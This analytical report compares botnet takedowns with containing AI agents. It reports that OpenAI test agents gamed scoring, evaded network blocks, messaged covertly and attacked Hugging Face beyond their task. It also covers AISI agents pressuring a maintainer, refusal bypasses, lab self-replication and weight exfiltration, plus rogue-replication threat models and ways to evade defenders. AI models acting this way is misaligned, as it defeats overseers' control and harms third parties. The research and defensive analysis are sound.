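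Reports differ on what happened next. In November 2024 the security ratings company SecurityScorecard said that Volt Typhoon had begun to rebuild its botnet, according to Vumetric's *Volt Typhoon rebuilds malware botnet following FBI disruption* (2024) and SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. SecurityWeek adds that the botnet used the same core infrastructure and techniques as before. But Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation* (2026) reports that the original KV network is largely defunct and that JDY is the part that has recovered. The two accounts are compatible if SecurityScorecard was mostly seeing JDY.

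JDY now has more than 1,500 devices, about as many as before the takedown. Lumen says it has more than doubled, which is true when measured from its low point in January 2024. Its methods have changed more than its size. JDY used to consist entirely of two models of Cisco router, and it now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers. Its operators send it new rules for recognising vulnerable equipment. Soon after a flaw in products from the security company Fortinet was disclosed, JDY scanned for those products more often. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the American military and related organisations.

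The action against the KV routers was probably a lasting success by the twelve-month definition, and it involved no arrests. It had less effect on Volt Typhoon. The operators may have decided that a network the FBI had exposed was not worth saving when they could use others.

### Other botnets run for governments

American authorities have repeated the method several times. In January 2024 a court-authorised operation neutralised a network of hundreds of routers controlled by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of Botnet*. In September 2024 the FBI disrupted Raptor Train, a much larger Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes it to Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded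 company in Beijing. Customers could log in to the company's application, control infected devices and choose attacks from a menu.

The FBI took over the company's servers and used them to send a disabling command to the malware. Someone flooded the FBI's own servers with traffic during the operation but did not stop it. Raptor Train had been running for more than four years by then, and researchers had known about it for 14 months. In early 2025 the FBI deleted PlugX, another piece of Chinese malware, from more than 4,000 American computers.

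In the latest operation, in August 2026, the FBI seized domains used by QScan and QTRouter, two systems run by a Chinese group. The group has called itself QTFY, according to the FBI, NSA and Cyber National Mission Force's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). QScan looked for vulnerable devices, and QTRouter disguised traffic from China by sending it through infected devices. The Justice Department said the seizures left both systems inoperable, according to MeriTalk, an American news site about government technology.

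Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, explains that the seizures worked because the domain names were written into the software. He also thinks China will rebuild, and describes a "discover, disrupt, rebuild, and hack cycle". The group's customers included China's Ministry of State Security and its army. Seizing the domain names did not erase the group's database in China, which held nearly ten years of scanning results. The result at twelve months won't be known until August 2027.

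These operators do care about money. QTFY works for a private company in Nanjing, and Integrity Technology Group sold access to its botnet. But the buyers want intelligence, so a botnet can be worth paying for even if it earns nothing from its victims. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster* describes a provider whose shared network lets hackers check their routes into targets and hide their activity. If one such provider closes, its customers can presumably hire another.

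In 2025 American prosecutors charged 12 Chinese contract hackers and law enforcement officers, but the charges have not visibly led to any arrests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* describes the defendants in one of the cases, two of them alleged government officials, as still at large. Charges may make travel risky for hackers and embarrass their employers, but a government that ordered the hacking has no reason to hand them over.

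### What the operator contributes

An operator does at least six things for a botnet, and seizing its servers or domains takes away only some of them.

An operator's most immediate job after a takedown is to repair the damage. A seizure leaves the operator able to do this, and Volt Typhoon's hackers tried in December 2023. They failed because the FBI was cleaning the routers and Lumen kept blocking the servers. Mozi can replace lost devices automatically, but only a person can replace the website that its devices are supposed to report to.

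Seizure doesn't stop an operator from choosing new methods. Somebody had to decide which other devices JDY should infect, and write or adapt the code to infect them. Arrest may not be enough if the code is public, since other people kept developing Mirai after its creators pleaded guilty.

Police can take over some botnets by seizing their servers, as they did with Emotet and Raptor Train, because the infected machines obey whoever runs those servers. Conficker's machines accepted only commands signed with a key that its owners presumably still held. If an operator keeps such a key on a laptop at home, police would need to seize the laptop, which may be useless without the owner's password.

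Operators also pay suppliers. QTFY buys corporate subscriptions to a commercial service that carries its traffic into China. According to Lumen, this is easier than managing more infected devices. Seizing domains doesn't affect that account. Freezing money can, as with the booters that lost their PayPal accounts, but a government can usually pay again. Conficker and Mozi have lasted partly because they need no supplier. The owners of the infected devices unknowingly provide the electricity and the internet connection.

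Seizures can take away partners' trust more easily than one might expect. Booters lost most of their visitors after the seizures of December 2022, even when they came back under new names. LockBit's affiliates were harder to drive away, and exposure and sanctions probably did more than the seizure. Among the buyers of state botnets, China's security ministry is unlikely to lose confidence in a contractor because the FBI has criticised the contractor, but it might if the contractor kept losing its networks.

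Finally, an operator can decide to stop. Seizure can encourage that decision, as it did for some booter operators, but the choice is still the operator's. Emotet's operators stopped sending spam in 2023 without any known arrest. But malware can keep running on infected machines unless the operator also shuts it down there. If Mozi's authors sent the 2023 update, they tried to close their botnet and only partly succeeded. Conficker kept infecting computers after its owners abandoned it.

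### Static malware and adaptive operators

The ownerless botnets kept the methods they had when their operators left. No new versions of Conficker appeared after 2009, and researchers found nothing new in Mozi in 2025. The botnets whose operators were out of reach changed when defenders acted against them. Volt Typhoon's hackers moved to backup servers within weeks, and JDY expanded to new kinds of devices over the following two years.

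The comparison rests on few cases, and the sample is biased toward malware that can survive without an operator. Conficker and Mozi were still there to study because they could spread by themselves. Malware that needs daily attention, like KV, would have disappeared soon after its operators left, and few people would have noticed. Mozi was also observed for only ten months.

Still, a simple mechanism explains the difference. The malware could copy itself, but only people could write a new version, find a new flaw or notice gaps in a defence. None of these botnets devised new methods without an operator, so we can't tell from them whether a fixed defence would hold against an attacker that could.

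## Have AI agents attacked or spread without a human controller?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack, but their developer was running them and switched them off once it found out. Public evidence up to August 2026 shows no case of an AI agent keeping itself running outside the control of its developer or user. In laboratories, researchers have told agents to copy themselves onto new machines, and some succeeded. A criminal has run a botnet through an AI agent, but he directed the agent himself, so police could have stopped the operation by arresting him.

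### A botnet run through an AI agent

Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who controlled eight computers at a dental clinic. The researchers obtained 200 logs of his sessions in March and April 2026 with Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which computers were online, and the AI model wrote the code, set up the servers and sent the commands. Trend Micro reports that he contributed 11% of the text in the logs, which is a poor measure of his share of the work because he chose the goals and decided when to act.

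In March, security software began to block the connections between the clinic's computers and his server, so he decided to move to a new one. He had the AI summarise the old set-up in a two-page guide, then gave it a one-line instruction to study the move. The new server was running six minutes later, but when he came back from a break, none of the clinic's computers had connected to it. The AI worked out that the internet service carrying their traffic was splitting it between the two servers, and told him to turn off the old one. All the computers had reconnected two hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction, though his break took up much of that time.

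No police were involved, but seizing a server probably wouldn't have disrupted him much, because his entire control system fits into three text files of about five kilobytes. Trend Micro concludes that takedowns still work but matter less when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond. This is plausible for servers, but the clinic's machines apparently reached both servers at the same address, so taking over his domain name would probably have cut them off however fast he could start new servers. It's also unclear whether his method, which worked for eight machines, would work for a million.

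Arresting him would have removed the only person giving the AI instructions, but someone with little technical skill might still have used his guide with another AI agent. Trend Micro expects criminals to share such guides on forums, but its evidence comes from one man's logs.

One of the man's files identified him as an authorised security tester, which was usually enough to get the AI model's help. But the model refused when he asked for a program that would spread across a network and infect as many machines as possible, and he moved on to other tasks. He therefore never got the self-spreading feature that has kept Mozi and Conficker going without their operators.

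### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

That July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to use a particular security flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined the logs of about 1,300 agents. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it, and they warn that it made mistakes. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased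 research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fake success. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. After getting around the block on internet access, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to look for clues about how the exercises were scored.

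The attack was unnecessary even for that purpose. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden texts, but they assumed in their written reasoning that a second check would examine how they got the texts. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up such a check.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also set up a channel from which the captured servers fetched new commands every five seconds, much like a botnet's command-and-control server.

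The agents divided an operator's work among themselves. The agent that started the message board later passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and more computing budget left. The second agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents took over coordinating once the attack on Hugging Face began. Losing one coordinator would therefore probably not have ended the attack, just as LockBit survived the loss of individual affiliates.

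No human chose the target. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected the attack to help with cheating and were inclined to help other agents.

The test conditions may have helped cause the attack, since OpenAI told the agents to hack something, removed the usual safeguards and gave many of them an impossible task. METR thinks the filters on OpenAI's public models would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But similar behaviour had appeared in May, during an ordinary training exercise. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach, and it tried to break through the package store to get to the internet. So an impossible task can be enough to prompt an attempted break-in, even when the task has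 nothing to do with hacking.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had a warning two weeks before the attack. On 27 June its monitoring detected agents scanning the internal network. The responders traced this to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI then discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights, so it took the store offline, revoked their access and switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages.

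Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages in the new store by a different method. In botnet terms, this was a technical disruption that lasted about two days. OpenAI had closed the gaps it knew about but then started new agents of the same kind, many with impossible tasks. It also reports that it had trained the research model while the earlier message board existed, which may be why agents found a replacement so quickly.

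Hugging Face detected the break-in and locked the agents out on 13 July, two days after they first got in. Most of them had already stopped. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents shut them down. The shutdown probably wasn't a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't become suspicious until a week later.

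Some of the remaining agents found that their stolen credentials no longer worked, and they waited or told the others. This is only weak evidence that agents give up after a lockout, because the coordinators were gone and the attack had produced no useful information about the scoring.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous system of AI agents, but it couldn't identify the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

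On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over part of its own systems. Responders found login details for Hugging Face among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began and more than three weeks after the first alert, Hugging Face told the responders that it had already replaced two of the same credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day.

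The clean-up resembled a botnet takedown. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights.

By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work using the research model and its close relatives, and had locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found another version still running and stopped it. OpenAI had missed this version even though it owned the models and controlled the machines they ran on. These dates come from OpenAI's own account, which METR did not check.

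### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident later that month and found it sooner. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with access to the open internet and with some safety filters switched off. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took actions against real people and organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. We can't conclude that Mythos 5 was more prone to this without knowing how many runs used each model.

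Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes.

The activity began on 25 July. Three days later, AISI noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems and started an investigation within an hour, according to the news site Cyber Daily. It ended the tests and cut off all access to the models the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had far fewer agents to watch than OpenAI, and OpenAI had made the Hugging Face attack public four days before AISI's agents began to misbehave.

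Pinsent Masons adds that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but OpenAI's agents ignored instructions about which flaw to use.

In both incidents the agents had a controller who was able and willing to stop them. The delay was the time the controller took to find out what the agents were doing. An arrest would not have helped, since neither organisation needed to be forced to act.

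### Agents that copy themselves in laboratories

An agent that ran on machines of its own choosing would be harder to stop. Air, Volkov and colleagues tested whether current models can do this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told an agent to break into another machine and install a working copy of an AI model there, along with the software it needs to act as an agent. Each target machine ran a website with one simple security flaw. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

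The tested versions of Qwen, a family of models whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and can't access their own weights, so the researchers had them copy a Qwen model instead. The results for Claude and GPT therefore measure the ability to break in and install a model, which is only part of self-replication.

The table shows seven of the ten models. Many runs ended with the model refusing the task, and Air and colleagues leave those out of their success rates. The last column, calculated from their counts, includes those runs as failures.

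| Model | Model copied | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
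| GPT-5, August 2025 | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The rate without refusals is the better guide to what a determined criminal could do. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and the researchers could get around the refusals by describing the task as a safety test or a hacking competition. Further training can also remove refusals from a model whose weights are public. The rates are rough because the samples are small. For Qwen3.6-27B, 16 successes in 48 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 47%.

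Breaking in was often easier than copying. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target in all 37 runs that it didn't refuse, but it produced a working copy in only six. Three months later, its successor did so in 29 of 36. Most of the improvement came from getting the copied model to run.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one to India. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers ended the experiment.

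This was a single demonstration on targets the researchers had prepared. In repeated tests with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, copies succeeded in 9% of attempts at a second machine and, excluding refusals, in 6% of attempts at a third. At a 9% success rate, a copy would have to attack about 11 suitable machines on average to produce one more copy. Each successful copy takes 30 to 60 minutes.

Few machines are suitable targets, because the target needs powerful graphics processors and, for the larger model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. The test machines had no firewalls or intrusion detection, and they stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers also gave the agents the target's address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right processors and are also open to attack.

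### The International AI Safety Report's assessment

Three months before these results, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that draws on more than 100 experts, gave a more cautious assessment. It concluded that current models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. It added that models had avoided being shut down only in certain laboratory settings.

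The two assessments disagree less than they seem to. Air's agents stole machines, so they never faced an identity check. The safety report's chart of replication skills shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are older than any model in the table above. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same month as the report. The best model can now break into easy targets and install a copy of another model in most attempts, so the report's conclusion is out of date for those steps. Air and colleagues did not test whether an agent could pay for its own machines, hide from defenders or recover after someone shut down some of its copies.

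### No known survivor outside human control

To be outside anyone's control, an agent would need to run its model on machines that neither its developer nor its user could switch off, and to keep going when someone tried to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models apparently stayed on computers OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's description of the break-in mentions no attempt to copy a model elsewhere. The dental clinic's botnet depended on a Google model and on a man who told it what to do. Qwen's copies ran independently of the original machine, but on computers the researchers had rented.

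Agents have also shown little sign of trying to replicate unprompted. Air and colleagues cite a December 2025 report in which AISI described no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' success rate on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its own weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%.

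That result suggests a model may try to copy itself when copying serves a goal it already has. The Hugging Face attack makes this more worrying, because those agents broke into a company to improve their chances of passing a test. An agent might copy itself for an equally mundane reason, such as running out of computing budget before finishing a task.

The lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that none exist. OpenAI learned whose systems its agents had broken into partly because the victim had noticed and gone public. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder, so a recent case might not be known yet. An agent copying itself would leave traces, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors. But these can look like ordinary work at companies that run AI models, which are the most likely to have the machines an agent would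 need.

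## What does containment lose without a controller, a payer or a profit motive?

If an AI agent has no controller, police can still arrest whoever released it, but the arrest won't stop its copies from repairing the damage after a takedown. Police also have no bills to trace if the agent runs on stolen machines, and cutting its income won't make it quit if it isn't trying to make money.

An agent can have some of these features without the others. A criminal might set an agent to earn money and then go to prison while it keeps running on servers billed to his credit card. That agent would have a payer and a profit motive but no controller. OpenAI was both the controller and the payer of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but those agents had no profit motive.

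### No controller

Arresting an operator removes somebody who would otherwise repair the operation. When Emotet lost two administrators, its other members had to manage without what those two knew. Each copy of an AI model has all the model's skills, so when one is deleted, the others lose only a machine and any notes it hadn't shared.

This makes a partial clean-up much less useful. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a week and defenders then delete a fraction c of all copies. Each week the population is multiplied by

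(1 + b)(1 − c)

so it shrinks only if c is greater than b/(1 + b). If each copy makes one new copy a week, defenders have to delete more than half of all copies every week. Suppose they delete 99% of 10,000 copies in one raid and then stop. The remaining 100 would be back to 10,000 in just under seven weeks. The doubling rate is invented, and growth would slow as suitable machines ran out. But owners cleaned up Conficker at only about 0.9% a week, which would not hold back a population growing by even 1% a week.

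Police also arrest people to get what they know and hold, such as Conficker's signing key or the logins on the computer of LockBit's alleged developer. An agent's secrets may have no single holder. But a captured copy could be a better source than a suspect in one way, because its files may include its instructions, its passwords and a written record of its reasoning. METR's investigators relied mainly on such records to learn why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They had the records because OpenAI kept the logs, but an agent on a stolen machine could delete its own.

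Arrests also frighten people who are still free. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that something similar could work on AI systems, because a system considering a takeover would be less sure of succeeding if society could cope with shutting down networks or power stations to contain it. This could deter only an agent that plans far ahead and would lose something by failing. An agent that expects deletion anyway has little reason to hold back. The Hugging Face attack is not encouraging, because the agents broke in even though they expected somebody to check their methods. The threat of prison can still deter people from releasing such agents.

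A court can also order a controller to stop every copy, wherever it runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, notes that nobody has the authority to shut down a self-sustaining population of agents everywhere. Each company can clean only its own machines, and police need legal authority in each country.

Defenders may not know that there is no controller. Nobody has established who sent the 2023 command that shut down most of Mozi, and Hugging Face couldn't identify the model that had attacked it. An agent whose controller is hiding would look much like one without a controller. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need for shaping the international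 response. A government that suspects a rival state will respond very differently from one that thinks everybody is a victim.

### No payer

Each payment from a criminal operator to a supplier leaves a record that investigators can follow, and often an account that somebody can close. An agent on stolen machines leaves no such records because the machines' owners pay the running costs, as they do for Conficker and Mozi.

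Who can shut down an agent depends on what it has stolen. If it uses a stolen account with an AI company, its model runs on that company's computers, and the company can cancel the account and look at the logs. If it has its own copy of the weights on somebody else's machine, no AI company can switch it off, but the machine's owner can after noticing it.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train but only a few to run. It puts the weights of the largest openly available models at about one terabyte. An H100, a common AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold those weights, though running the model takes additional memory. At up to 700 watts each, the 13 processors would draw about nine kilowatts, which is unlikely to stand out in an office building's electricity use. Barnett thinks a dangerous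 model could very likely run on a cluster too small for governments to monitor.

Relying on stolen machines also limits an agent. AI processors are expensive and in demand, so their owners have a reason to notice when somebody else is using them. An agent that loses a stolen machine has to break into another, whereas a criminal with money can rent a replacement within minutes. Having no payer makes an agent harder to trace, but it may also keep the agent small.

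### No profit motive

Many criminals stop committing a crime when they can no longer make money from it, as some booter operators did after the seizures of December 2022. Cutting off income won't stop an agent that isn't trying to earn money, unless it needs money to keep running. Volt Typhoon's hackers worked for a government and weren't trying to make money from their victims, but somebody still had to pay them.

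Whether an agent without a profit motive is more persistent than a criminal depends on when its goal counts as finished. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. When some of them found that their stolen passwords no longer worked, they waited or told the others. An agent told to make as many copies of itself as possible would never be finished. Defenders would therefore want to know an agent's instructions before deciding how to contain it.

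Without a profit motive, there may also be no partners. LockBit depended on the trust of its affiliates and victims, and the police damaged that trust. Copies of one model that share their work without payment have no commissions to argue about and no names to protect. They could still distrust one another's messages, especially if defenders had forged some, but public embarrassment wouldn't make them leave.

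### The LockBit operation against copies of one model

Suppose LockBit's administrator and all its affiliates had been copies of one AI model on stolen machines. The copies break into companies, steal data and encrypt files as LockBit did, but no human directs them. The table compares what each police measure did to the real group with what it would probably have done to the copies.

| Measure | Effect on LockBit | Probable effect on the copies |
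|---|---|---|
| Seizing the leak site and control panels | New leak site within days | New site, perhaps within hours |
| Seizing the source code | Police could study the ransomware | The same, but any copy could write new code |
| Freezing over 200 cryptocurrency accounts | Lost money | None, unless they need money to run |
| Obtaining about 1,000 decryption keys | Some victims might recover files | The same |
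| Exposing nearly 200 affiliates | Probably helped to drive affiliates away | None |
| Showing that LockBit kept stolen data | Gave victims a reason not to pay | Lower ransoms, which may not matter |
| Charging and sanctioning the administrator | May explain the fall in American victims | No person to charge |
| Arresting an alleged developer | Lost one contributor; gained evidence | No equivalent; deleting a copy costs one machine |
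| Arresting a man who ran hosting | Lost a supplier | None, since they have no supplier |

LockBit's decline probably came from lost trust, sanctions or both, and neither works against copies of an AI agent that have no reputation to lose and don't need income. A government could still ban companies from paying ransoms to particular cryptocurrency addresses. This would reduce the copies' income, but it would stop the attacks only if the copies were attacking for money.

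The copies would also avoid some problems that LockBit brought on itself, such as the disgruntled developer who leaked its ransomware program, because copies wouldn't argue over pay. They might well neglect a software update, though, as LockBit's administrator did, and then one flaw would let defenders into every server the copies had set up the same way.

Some police work would be more useful against the copies. Seizing servers would probably give defenders the model, if they didn't already have it, and they could study how it behaves. Police also wouldn't have to worry about affiliates taking their skills to Qilin or The Gentlemen, because deleted copies can't join a rival, though other criminals could still break into the same companies.

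Everything in the right-hand column assumes that the copies don't have to pay for anything they need. If they run out of stolen machines and start renting servers, freezing their money and arresting their host would work again.

### METR's agents that earn money

The best-known threat model for agents like these is rogue replication, which METR set out in 2024. A capable AI model gets beyond its developer's control, for example because somebody steals its weights. Agents running on the model earn money, spend it on compute to run more copies, and avoid being shut down as their numbers grow. The threat model doesn't assume that they run on stolen machines. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening at scale. As an illustration, it estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took 5% of the market for business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals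 pose as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment.

Agents with no controller still have to pay for compute. They need bank or cryptocurrency accounts to receive stolen money, and a seller willing to provide the compute. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) name identity checks as one of the remaining barriers to autonomous replication, along with getting past realistic security and setting up copies that last. They warn that these barriers could fall within a few generations of models.

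The agents might leave a trail of rental bills. Assuming an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the 13 needed for a one-terabyte model would cost $26 an hour, or about $19,000 a month. At that rate, an income of $100 million a year would pay for roughly 440 such clusters running continuously. Each cluster could run many agents at once, so there could be far more than 440 agents. But each cluster would also produce a monthly bill that a rental company could question. Smaller models would produce smaller bills.

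The agents could avoid rental companies by buying processors and setting up their own hidden clusters. METR judged that authorities would find it impractical to track these down if the agents were as good at security as human experts. Agents would presumably need people to rent rooms, take deliveries and plug in machines. Police could arrest and question those people and offer them deals, so some of the usual methods would work again. But a courier who thinks he is working for a small AI company may know very little.

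METR's judgement depends heavily on how well the agents keep their clusters separate. Suppose each cluster has a 1% chance each month of making a mistake that reveals it. With 100 clusters, the chance that at least one is exposed in a given month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the clusters share a bank account or a message channel, one mistake could expose many of them. If they share nothing, defenders who find one cluster have to start again to find the next. Spanish police caught Mariposa's operator after a single mistake, but he was one man rather than many separate clusters. OpenAI's agents put their messages in a shared store that investigators could later read, although nobody had given them the task of hiding.

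People at METR disagreed about how large such a population would become. One reason to doubt it would grow large is that criminals and companies can run the same kinds of agents openly or under human direction, which would drive down the price of anything rogue agents could sell. An agent that also has to pay for hiding would struggle to make a profit. An agent that steals its compute has lower costs than any honest competitor, but it is limited by how much it can steal. So it is probably easier for an agent population to be either hard to trace or well supplied than to be both.

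### Would hunted agents stay small?

Segerie and Epiphanie Gedeon, of the French Center for AI Safety, argued in a 2024 essay that people concerned about AI risk were neglecting autonomous replication. They were most worried about agents that could also adapt, for example by changing themselves to avoid detection. They thought such an agent would be almost impossible to get rid of once it was loose, because anybody could download and restart the model, and one surviving copy could spread again. Even turning off the internet, which cities depend on for food, wouldn't be enough in their view, because copies could lie dormant on local computers.

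The argument also relies on natural selection. Grey and Segerie explain that copies that evade detection, earn money efficiently or resist interference would gradually replace the others. After many rounds, the remaining agents would be good at surviving, whatever their original goal was.

Critics of the essay replied that such agents would constantly have to hide from people trying to shut them down and would have far less compute than the leading AI companies. To remain dangerous, they would have to improve as fast as those companies' models. If they grew large enough to spend a lot of money, banks and police would notice. The critics were more worried about the millions of AI systems that companies deploy deliberately, because those systems don't need to steal compute or hide. They also argued that a world able to pause AI development would be able to suppress rogue agents.

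Defenders of the essay answered some of this by arguing that if AI companies paused, rogue agents could catch up by continuing to improve. They said the agents might also steal better models instead of developing them. Gedeon was unsure whether the agents would keep improving or level off, and saw this as one of the main points in dispute.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Segerie and Gedeon had the better case on whether agents could be eradicated, and their critics on how powerful agents would become. Both can be right, as with Conficker, which still infected nearly a million machines after six years but had stopped doing much harm. An agent might similarly survive for years as a nuisance, but the worry is that it could also become more powerful.

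Evidence since 2024 has weakened the critics' case in some respects. They were writing when replication was mostly hypothetical, but in 2026 Air and colleagues' agents broke into prepared machines and installed working models there. One of the models that copied itself, Qwen3.6-27B, has about 27 billion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card, though compression may make the model less capable. Rogue agents would also not have to do all their own research, because companies keep publishing better models. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. That range is too wide to predict when a dangerous model will fit on a home computer, but it suggests that a shortage of compute will matter less over time.

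The critics were mostly right about detection, since Hugging Face locked out its intruders within days. But OpenAI took weeks to connect its own agents to the attack. A company that doesn't expect rogue agents may overlook them even when it has the logs.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped control, gives some support to both sides. An agent that has just begun gathering resources may leave obvious traces, but a more capable one may learn to hide them. More compute makes an agent more capable, which could help it get still more compute. The study says current agents can't yet replicate fully on their own with publicly available techniques. This claim relies on a 2025 AISI assessment, so it doesn't account for Air and colleagues' results. In that work, the agents still had help because the researchers chose the targets and supplied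 their addresses.

The evidence for natural selection is much weaker. Selection needs copies that differ, and copying a file normally produces an identical file. The mix of Mozi's variants shifted over time, but no new variant appeared while researchers were watching. An AI agent could create differences by rewriting its own instructions or retraining itself, but nobody has observed a population of agents doing this outside a laboratory for long enough to see which copies spread most.

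### What defenders gain

An AI attacker has some weaknesses that a human criminal doesn't. The first is its need for powerful processors. Mozi can run on a cheap camera and Conficker could use any unpatched Windows computer, but a capable AI model needs hardware that most homes and offices don't have. Barnett notes that large data centres hold the great majority of the world's AI processing power, so most of the places where a very capable agent could run belong to a few companies that can look for it. This advantage for defenders is shrinking as smaller models improve and more processors spread around the world, some of them smuggled and missing from official records.

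Large models are also slow to move. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. Emotet's whole program could reach a victim in seconds. Network staff can look for terabyte-sized transfers, although these may not stand out at a company that downloads AI models every day.

Identical copies of an agent are likely to share weaknesses. If defenders know which model they are facing and can get its weights, they can run it on their own machines and test a trap thousands of times before using it. Police could never rehearse an operation against Khoroshev that way. The agent would struggle to correct the flaw, because retraining takes more compute than running, although it could sometimes work around it by changing its written instructions. The advantage is smaller if several different models work together, as they did in the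 Hugging Face attack. It also depends on identifying the model, which Hugging Face couldn't do alone.

Russia won't hand over Khoroshev, and China won't hand over its government's hackers, but a rogue agent that harms everybody has no citizenship and no state to protect it. Its machines are still in some country, though, and that country's government has to let somebody clean them. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let foreigners inspect military data centres. A government might also keep a captured agent for its own use, which would give the agent a controller again.

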